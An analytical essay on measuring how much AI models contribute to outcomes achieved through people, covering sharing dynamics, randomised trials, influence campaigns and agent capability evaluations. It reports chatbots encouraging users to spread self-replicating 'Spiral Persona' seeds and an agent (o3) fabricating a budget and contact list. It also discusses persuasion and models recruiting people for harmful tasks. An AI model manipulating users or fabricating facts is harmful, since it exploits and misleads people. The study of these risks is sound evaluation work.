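If the neighbours' willingness rises by three percentage points, attendance rises from 200 to 500. If R stayed at 0.5, the model would have to persuade 250 residents directly instead of 100 to achieve the same increase. A 1% increase in initial contacts raises the total by 1%, whereas a 1% increase in R raises it by about R / (1 − R) percent, which is 1% when R is 0.5, 4% when it is 0.8 and 9% when it is 0.9. If attendance jumps after the organisers switch to a new model, a slight change in the neighbours' willingness could be the reason.

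The model can also influence R, because some messages are easier to pass on than others. An evaluator would therefore need to estimate R for the model's message and for a baseline message sent to similar people. Even then, the 400 people who came through neighbours did so because of both the message and the people who repeated it.

The branching model leaves out some features of real sharing, such as neighbours knowing many of the same people, which makes R fall as the news spreads. Results also vary widely by chance. If the number of people each person brings in follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts, with a mean of 0.8, about 45% of initial contacts bring in nobody, although the average total is still five. Accounts with 600,000 followers make results even more uneven, so one post that spreads widely is weak evidence about the AI model that wrote it.

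Fake sharing can make R look larger than it is. In the Rybar case, OpenAI found four Telegram posts by different accounts, and two of the posts quoted the other two. All four texts matched comments from the same ChatGPT account, but an outside observer might have taken the quotations for readers sharing posts they liked.

### Trials in which participants influence one another

Sharing also complicates randomised trials through spillover, which is an effect on people who never dealt with the model, passed on by those who did. Spillover can make a trial understate the model's effect. In the earlier lottery among residents, word of mouth in the comparison group reduced the measured effect from 80 people to 50.

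It can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose the hall has 440 seats and would have filled up anyway, with 220 people from each group. The message makes its recipients arrive earlier, so 260 of them get in and only 180 of the others do. The trial would show a gain of 80, although total attendance would still be 440.

One remedy is to randomise whole groups. Researchers might recruit many towns of 2,000 people, then send the message to half the residents in some towns and to nobody in the rest.

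| Share who attend (invented figures) | Got the message | Did not get it |
|---|---|---|
| Towns where half the residents get it | 30% | 25% |
| Towns where nobody gets it | | 22% |

Comparing residents within the towns where messages were sent gives an effect of 5 percentage points. The towns without messages, where attendance was 22%, provide a better baseline. Attendance was 8 points above that baseline among residents who got the message and 3 points above it among their neighbours who didn't. In a town of 2,000 where half the residents got the message, that makes 80 + 30 = 110 extra people, more than twice the 50 that the comparison within the town would give.

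Randomising groups costs precision, because residents of one town share a local newspaper, a council and the weather. If each group has m people, and ρ measures how alike they are on a scale from 0 to 1, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With 1,000 people measured in each town and ρ at only 0.01, the factor is about 11. A trial with 40,000 people in 40 towns would be about as precise as one that assigned 3,600 people individually. Adding towns improves precision much more than measuring more people in each.

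The groups also have to be mostly separate. Towns may work for a message about a local meeting, but a post on X can reach friends anywhere. Researchers can group people by who they talk to instead of where they live, though some friendships will always cross the boundaries.

### Spiral Personas

In 2025, thousands of posts appeared on Reddit in which chatbots seemed to be using people to spread their messages. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, called the chatbot characters behind them "Spiral Personas" because their messages kept returning to spirals, recursion and AI consciousness. Users reported that their chatbot had awakened. Many then posted manifestos it had written, or "seeds", prompts designed to bring out a similar character in other people's chatbots. Some saved "spores", files that could restore a particular character. Lopez reports that the chatbots often encouraged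 these projects, and that many of the users seemed unlikely to have started one on their own.

Lopez looked through hundreds and perhaps thousands of possible accounts by hand. There were almost no cases before January 2025, and they multiplied at the start of April. The great majority seemed to have begun with GPT-4o.

The best evidence that the model contributed is that people with little in common posted about the same unusual themes. Some were upset to find that others had published "their" insights, which suggests they had not copied the ideas. In the branching model, those users were initial contacts, not people brought in by other users. If most cases began this way, R may have been low, and the model was responsible for more of the spread than the talk of seeds and spores implies. But some users had started with a seed they found online, and others may have forgotten where they first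 saw an idea.

The timing is less informative. Lopez suspects that an update to ChatGPT on 27 March, just before the surge, caused it. Users often credited an update on 10 April that let ChatGPT remember past conversations, though Lopez thinks it came too late. The phenomenon declined in August, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. But OpenAI brought the model back within days, and comments written entirely by chatbots seem to have peaked in June and July, so the decline may have started before the retirement. Attributing the surge to an update or the decline to the retirement relies on a before-and-after comparison, which has the same weakness as the study of DC Weekly.

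Lopez's search also lacks a denominator, because it covered people who had posted and could not count those who had similar conversations but posted nothing. Suppose 10,000 people posted after chatbots encouraged them to. That would be half of those encouraged if there were 20,000 of them, but only one in a thousand if there were ten million. The missing denominator also affects Lopez's list of risk factors, which includes heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism. These could be common among the users who posted simply because they are common among people who talk to chatbots for hours or write about it on Reddit.

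Lopez tried a few seeds on a later model, ChatGPT 5, and about half the time they produced a similar character. This measures one link in the chain, but R depends on all of them. Suppose 200 people see each seed, 0.5% try it, it works for half of those, and 40% of the people for whom it works post a seed of their own. Then

R = 200 × 0.005 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

A seed that always worked would raise R to 0.4 and the total per initial contact from 1.25 people to about 1.7. If people instead became twice as likely to try seeds and twice as likely to post them, R would be 0.8 and the total would be 5 people.

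One reader objected in the comments on Lopez's post that it never explains why people did any of this. If users believed that their chatbot was a conscious being in distress, posting on its behalf was an understandable, though probably misguided, act of kindness. The reader compared the post to a description of Christianity as a strange text that makes its hosts build large halls, with no mention of what Christians believe. The reader argued that without an account of people's reasons, nobody can predict which texts will spread. Another commenter replied that the pattern of copying can be studied whether or not the beliefs are true. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about why people hold the beliefs and act on them.

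Lopez replied that most of these users took the ideas at least somewhat seriously, and that many acted out of a sense of self-importance the chatbot had encouraged. Lopez also argued that a relationship can be parasitic even if the person enters it willingly.

Users' reasons matter for measuring the model's contribution because they affect what would have happened without it. Someone who set out to awaken a chatbot might have found another one that played along. Lopez accepts that users often wanted this behaviour and wanted to show it off. Someone who asked GPT-4o for a recipe and ended up writing manifestos probably would not have written them without the model. Both people chose freely, but the model had a much larger effect on the second.

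OpenAI could have measured the effect by keeping a random group of users on the version from before 27 March and counting how many in each group later shared seeds or manifestos. The difference between the groups would probably have understated the total effect, because users of the old version could still come across seeds online.

### A campaign whose side won

In June 2026, OpenAI described a covert campaign it named "Data Center Bandwagon", which targeted American data centres. The people behind it probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. They used ChatGPT to write comments and draw comic strips blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. Accounts that appeared to be fake posted these on X alongside links to real news stories. OpenAI found no evidence of meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity.

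Five months later, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centres lost 40 of these votes, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026).

Opinion polls moved in the same direction. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, cites a poll from August 2025 in which registered voters were evenly split on having a data centre nearby, and another from May 2026 in which 71% were opposed. The campaign was active during the winter between the two polls. Someone could conclude from the dates alone that it had worked extremely well.

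Some prominent people did blame China for the opposition to data centres. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge data centre planned in Utah, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that protest organisers were working for the Chinese government. He later said he had no evidence (Richards, 2026, *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*). In August, Walker (2026) reported in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* on about 200 accounts from a suspected Chinese bot farm. The accounts are only evidence of an attempt, not of the effect claimed in the headline. Walker adds that polls showed opposition was already widespread.

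An outcome is evidence for a campaign's effect only if it was more likely with the effect than without it. Suppose someone thought before the vote that there was a 5% chance that the campaign had made a real difference. Suppose also that voters had a 99% chance of rejecting nearly all the data centres if it had, and a 95% chance if it had not. By Bayes' rule, the vote should raise the 5% to

(0.05 × 0.99) / (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 5.2%.

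A surprising result would have been more informative. If those chances had been 60% and 20%, the same vote would have raised the 5% to about 14%.

Voters would probably have rejected the data centres even without the campaign, because they had their own reasons. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) points to anger over utility costs and pollution, and to years of work by Black environmental organisers. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds a desire for local control. *Trump says China is driving anger at US data centres* (The Star, 2026) reports that people living near one site in Virginia complained of noise, fumes and gas turbines.

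Covert campaigns often pick causes that are already popular. OpenAI's report notes that foreign operators have long attached themselves to existing local issues and sincere beliefs. OpenAI's Ben Nimmo told reporters that "the debate existed already" (Brumfiel 2026, *The theory taking the rich by storm*). An operator that always joins the side gaining support will often see that side win, even if its posts change no votes.

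The posts' small audience is better evidence of their effect than the change between the two polls, which corresponds to tens of millions of registered voters. If the posts had persuaded 1,000 people directly, R would have to be 0.9999 for them to account for even ten million. Sharing on that scale would almost certainly have left traces online. OpenAI's finding of little impact is also more credible because the company depends on data centres and might have found it convenient to blame foreign propaganda for the opposition.

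None of this proves that the effect was zero. The comic strips were about prices in one power grid operator's auctions, so any effect on opinion should have been larger in the area that operator serves. Researchers could compare changes in opinion there with changes elsewhere, although higher electricity prices in that area would also turn people against data centres. The ballot outcomes are a poor test because data centres lost almost everywhere, so the results hardly vary. The margins of victory would be more useful, but such measures probably get onto the ballot mostly where residents have already organised against a project.

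## When a result achieved through people counts as the model's capability

A model that clearly helped produce a result may not be able to do so again for someone else or with less help. Developers and safety evaluators often have to judge whether it can before the model's release, when there are few real outcomes to count. They may overrate the model if they credit it with everything people achieved while using it, but they may miss important abilities if they ignore every result that needed human help.

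### Capability, outcome and team performance

Capability is what a model can bring about under stated conditions, including stated kinds of human help. C(m, h) is the share of attempts that succeed, across a stated range of settings, when model m works with people who may give help of kind h. This share changes with h, so a model has no single capability at a task. For example, if a model plans a public meeting in each of 100 towns, and an attempt succeeds if the hall is full, C(m, h) is the share of the 100 meetings that fill the hall when people may give help of kind h.

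| What people may do (invented figures) | Halls filled, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Carry out the model's instructions exactly | 10 |
| Also answer its questions about the town | 25 |
| Also correct its mistakes | 60 |
| Experienced organisers use its plan as they like | 85 |
| Experienced organisers work without the model | 80 |

The first four rows describe the same model. Someone who reports that it "can fill a hall" could mean any of them.

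The 85 in the fourth row measures the capability of a human–AI team. A council that employs these organisers needs to know it, but the organisers would have filled 80 halls without the model, so most of the 85 reflects their experience.

A realised outcome is what happened in one attempt, such as a full hall in one town. Even with literal-minded helpers, ten towns would have a full hall. A model can also have a capability that has never produced an outcome, because nobody has asked it to try or because its safeguards stop it.

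A description of the conditions behind a result needs detail to be useful. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two of the company's models designed proteins with hit rates above 20% across 15 targets, though rates for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. People had minimal involvement beyond the initial prompt. That prompt contained a protocol of roughly 16,000 words, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, and the models also had established open-source design tools and up to 12,500 hours of computing on advanced chips. The result still shows a capability, but one that depends on somebody knowing enough to write the protocol. Anthropic expects even better results when expert protein designers guide the model, and that guidance would mean a different value of h.

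### The AI Village event

AI Digest runs the AI Village, a project in which several AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) pursue long-term goals in public. In 2025, four agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that 23 people gathered in a San Francisco park on 18 June for what it calls the first event ever organised by AI.

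The agents, which used models including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, ran for about two hours a day. Each had a computer and internet access, and they shared a group chat that visitors could join. Many people contributed to the event.

| Contributor | What they supplied |
|---|---|
| The agents | The story, slides, website, sign-up form, publicity on Twitter, choice of park, search for a host, and feedback survey |
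| AI Digest's staff | A nudge towards a more ambitious goal than writing a story, the instruction to stop looking for a venue and pick a park, and a person to livestream the event |
| Visitors and Twitter users | The idea of a 100-person event, an offer to phone a library, the discovery that the agents could book it online, a warning that the sign-up form was broken, and help with tests that screen out bots |
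| Larissa Schiavo, a volunteer | Hosting the event and reading the slides aloud |

The staff's instruction to pick a park may have mattered most, because without it there might have been nowhere to meet. Over 26 days the agents sent only eight emails to venues, and one venue they negotiated with turned out to cost $7,500. They had no money, because o3 had made up the budget.

Some visitors also hindered the agents by asking for emails about budgies or encouraging them to look at pictures of cats. The agents wasted far more time on their own. They spent four days looking for a list of 93 contacts that o3 had made up, and kept looking even after several people told them it didn't exist. With better-behaved visitors and a real budget, the same agents might have drawn a larger crowd.

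The novelty of an event run by AI probably drew some of the 23 attendees, but nobody measured how many. Some people might cross a city to see what AI agents had arranged, but would never do so just to hear an unknown story. That attraction was an effect of using AI, since a human organiser could not have offered it. But it should fade as such events become common, so it is poor evidence of how many people the agents could bring to an ordinary meeting. Organisers could estimate the effect of novelty by randomly assigning invitees to receive either an invitation with the AI organisers in the headline or one that mentions them only in the details.

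The event shows that these agents, with this much help and in this city, could get 23 people to a park at least once. AI Digest doesn't report how the guests heard about the event, so it's unclear how many came because of the agents' tweets and how many already followed the project. Falling short of 100 doesn't measure the agents' limits, because 100 was only a target.

The food at the event shows how easily a coincidence can look like a model's achievement. A visitor to the chat suggested that the agents order something, Schiavo proposed cheese pizza, and Claude Opus 4 tried to order it. A few minutes later, three cheese pizzas arrived. They were leftovers from a nearby running group that had no connection to the event.

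### The disputed enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Its gene sits beside a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, like those in CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

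Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, gives the company's account of the search:

1. The scientists gave the agents one brief, which was to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters.
2. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, across 949 sessions. In each task one agent did the work and a second reviewed it.
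3. An agent that was reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature.
4. The agents filed 19 reports for people to review.
5. Human scientists ran laboratory tests, which showed that the virus copies the repeats into separate short RNAs. They have not shown what the system does.

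Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes part of this account. *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026) reports his claim that he described the system in 2022 and shared the data with Claude. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he kept dissertation drafts and analyses in a private Claude account and told CNN that the two results are "essentially the same finding". He doesn't claim that Anthropic deliberately took his work, but thinks it more plausible that the search relied on much more human direction and prior knowledge than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic said in September that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, *The New York Times* reported.

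Other scientists also disagree about how much the agents did. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said such systems do "grunt work" very well when experts direct them, and noted that four of the six people who wrote the company's paper are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thinks the agent used its own judgment about what mattered in the data.

The dispute is about both who was first and what the model can do. If Mestre found the system first but his work never reached the model, the agents would have reached an expert's result independently in under a day, which would be good evidence of capability. But the discovery would have depended less on the agents than the announcement implied, since a person had already made it and might soon have published it. If his drafts did influence the model, the result would have depended partly on someone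 having already found the answer.

Human direction could have entered at several points, and different records would reveal it.

| Question | Records that would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| How much did the brief give away? | The full prompt, with any instructions built into the agents' software |
| Did anyone steer the search? | Complete, time-stamped transcripts of all 949 sessions |
| Did the team refine the brief after earlier failures? | A log of all previous runs |
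| How did people choose among the results? | All 19 reports, with the reviewers' notes |
| Did Mestre's work reach the model or the team? | Training and access records for his account, and dated copies of his drafts |

The company's paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), uses session transcripts as evidence that Claude noticed the repeats. The researchers also traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is fairly strong evidence that an agent spotted the pattern during the run. It doesn't show how much expertise went into the brief, or whether the agents would have looked in the right place without it.

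Repeating the search would test the model's capability better than any record of one run. Researchers could give the original brief to 20 fresh teams of agents, and give another 20 teams a brief written by someone with no training in biology. If 12 of the first 20 found the system and only one of the second 20 did, the original brief would have supplied much of what the search needed. For a fair test, the model must not have seen the announcement, and the agents must not be able to look it up.

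### Counts that shrink along the chain

The enzyme search started with 1.9 billion protein clusters and ended with 19 reports, one of which led to the announced system. Nobody has yet shown that the system is useful. Judging the agents by how much data they processed would give a very different impression from waiting for a working tool.

Software shows the same pattern. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

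A gap between how much work a team produces with AI and how much it releases can have more than one explanation. A team might write 100 changes a week and have enough reviewers to check 130. With AI it writes 280, all of them good, but reviewers only have time for 130. In another team, reviewers check all 280 and find only 130 worth releasing. Both teams release 30% more, even though the second team's model fails more than half the time. Reviewing a random sample of the first team's unreleased changes would reveal the difference.

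Developers may also add more features to each product without releasing more products, so a count of releases would miss part of the benefit. An evaluator should therefore measure the stage of the chain that matches the claim. Coding activity is a reasonable measure of how much a model helps people write code, but a claim that the model helps firms supply more useful software needs evidence from releases and users.

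### Capable models that look weak

A capable model can look weak when its good suggestions don't affect the outcome. In the study of medical scenarios described at the start, the models did far better when researchers consulted them directly than participants did with the models' help. Someone who saw only the participants' final answers might have concluded that the models had little medical knowledge.

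Here is an invented comparison of two models that give advice on running a meeting. Model A's advice is sound in 90 of 100 cases, but people carry out only 40% of its sound advice properly. Model B's advice is sound in 60 cases, and people carry out 60% of that properly. If only sound advice that people carry out properly succeeds, both models produce 36 successes:

0.90 × 0.40 = 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36.

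If training then gets people to carry out 80% of sound advice from either model, A will produce 72 successes and B 48. A trial before the training would have shown no difference between them.

Some losses can also come from how the model explains its advice. Model A's advice may be long and full of jargon, and explaining things clearly is a skill advisers need. To test for this, researchers could have an editor rewrite A's advice in plain language without changing the recommendations. If people then follow it properly much more often, the problem was the model's explanations. If they still ignore it, the cause may be distrust or a lack of time.

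The main danger for safety evaluators is treating one group's failure, such as that of the novices in the Active Site trial, as the limit of what anyone could do with the model.

### Four ways to separate the model from the people

Researchers can change one part of the combination at a time.

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the model and hold the people fixed | Whether these people do better with one model than with another | Other people might benefit more or less |
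| Vary the people and hold the model fixed | How much the result depends on who uses the model | It doesn't show what they would achieve without the model |
| Have people follow instructions literally and log every correction | Which parts of the task the model can't handle alone | Real users rarely behave this way |
| Replace the model with a human adviser | Whether the model does better than a person in the same role | The two may differ in speed or style as well as skill |

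Invented figures for attendance at town meetings show how the first two designs can mislead when used alone.

| Attendance per 100 people invited | Novice organisers | Experienced organisers |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 8 | 24 |
| Older model | 12 | 25 |
| Newer model | 22 | 28 |

Researchers who varied the model would find that the newer one adds 10 people among novices and 3 among experienced organisers. "Holding the people fixed" means using comparable groups rather than the same people, usually by assigning people to models at random, because someone who has already organised a meeting with one model is no longer a novice when she tries the next.

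The newer model helps novices far more than experienced organisers. Without any model, experienced organisers bring in 16 more people than novices do, but with the newer model they bring in only 6 more (28 compared with 22). Researchers who varied only the people would see just the second gap, and might wrongly conclude that the model works best for experienced organisers. Testing all the combinations avoids this mistake, but it takes a larger sample. A trial that splits people equally among four groups needs about four times as many participants to detect a difference between two effects as to detect a simple effect of the same size.

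Studies of real use often resemble the second design. Anthropic analyzed sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, and found that the agent does more good work for people who understand the task better. But people chose their own tasks, so experts may also have picked work that suited the agent. Comparing users also can't show how much the experts would have done without the agent.

In the third design, a helper does exactly what the model asks and writes down every time she has to depart from its instructions. The AI Village's group chat could serve as a rough log, since it records when people pointed out mistakes. Counting the entries isn't enough, because some corrections matter more than others. If the model books a hall for a day when it is closed, whether the meeting happens depends on a single correction, while ten corrections to the wording of a poster may change nothing.

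Researchers can measure how much helpers' corrections contribute by tossing a coin for each town to decide whether helpers there may point out mistakes for the rest of the project. If 60% of meetings succeed in towns where helpers may speak up and 20% succeed in the others, corrections add 40 percentage points to the success rate. Researchers would still need to stop anything dangerous. The log would also miss some help, because a helper who reads "put up posters" may choose the busiest street without noticing that she has made a decision.

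Hackenburg and colleagues used the fourth design to compare AI with expert persuaders. In one of their experiments, people rated how much they agreed with a UK policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, then had a text conversation with either an AI model or one of 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, without being told which. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations before the study. They were paid £140 an hour and had a week to prepare. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised agreement by 6.9 points. The AI raised it by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did (95% interval 4.3 to 7.5).

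In the donation experiment, the AI's lead was larger, even though the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity, Save the Children. Participants could donate from a £1 bonus, and the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers.

The AI's advantage depended partly on the format. In related experiments against elite debaters, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it tied with debaters they had coached, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). They didn't test this restricted version against the canvassers, who may also be better at persuading people in person than by typing.

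Whether to slow the model down depends on the claim being tested. A campaign that uses the model also gets its speed, so an estimate of what the campaign could achieve should include that speed. A test of whether the model argues better, message for message, should slow it down.

People also contributed to the result, because the researchers chose the AI's strategy of persuading with information. The size of the capability also depends on when they measured it. Across the three experiments on opinions, the AI's effect among people who answered a later survey fell from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4.

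### Getting other people to act

A good argument against removing human help from the estimate is that people routinely judge one another by what they get others to do. An architect who has never laid a brick can take credit for a house, and a campaign manager's main skill may be recruiting good volunteers. If evaluators counted only what a model does alone, every model without a robot body would score zero on any physical task, even if thousands of people were ready to carry out its requests.

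Results achieved through people matter for risk because a harmful act does the same damage whether a model carries it out or persuades a person to. A model that can recruit a chemist has access to some of the chemist's skills. In the petition experiments, models persuaded people to take at least small political actions, so an evaluation that ignored such influence would miss a real way that models can cause harm.

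The case for counting human help as the model's capability is strongest when the model obtained the help itself. Agents in the AI Village recruited people on a small scale. Claude Sonnet 3.7 asked on Twitter for a host, and Schiavo volunteered. Claude Opus 4 emailed two people who had signed up, and both agreed to help. The agents had not, however, asked for the instruction to give up on a venue. An evaluator could reasonably count the host as part of what the agents achieved and the instruction as one of the conditions they worked under.

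Recruiting one willing person doesn't establish a general ability to recruit. The people who helped the agents had sought out a project about AI agents, and many strangers would have ignored the same request. A result counts as a capability only if it recurs across different people and settings.

A simple calculation shows how much repetition adds. If a model succeeds in all of n randomly chosen towns, its true success rate is, with 95% confidence, at least

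0.05^(1/n).

One success in one town shows, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is at least 5%. Five successes in five towns raise that minimum to 55%, and 20 in 20 raise it to 86%. The towns have to be a fair sample of the places the claim covers. Five events in San Francisco with the same host would be weak evidence about a farming town in Wisconsin.

The persuasion research passes part of this test. In the experiments with laypeople and debaters, the AI had the advantage on all ten policy issues, and the advantage was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 participant subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined. This is good evidence that the advantage recurs across people. The evidence across settings is weaker, because every conversation took place by text between strangers, and the participants had agreed to take part in paid research.

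A result can recur even if most attempts fail. A safety evaluator may worry about a model that recruits only one person in a hundred if it can easily contact a great many people. Failures in a small test therefore provide limited reassurance. If a model asked 100 randomly chosen people for help with something harmful and all refused, the true rate of agreement could still be as high as about 3%, and at that rate 10,000 requests would recruit about 300 people.
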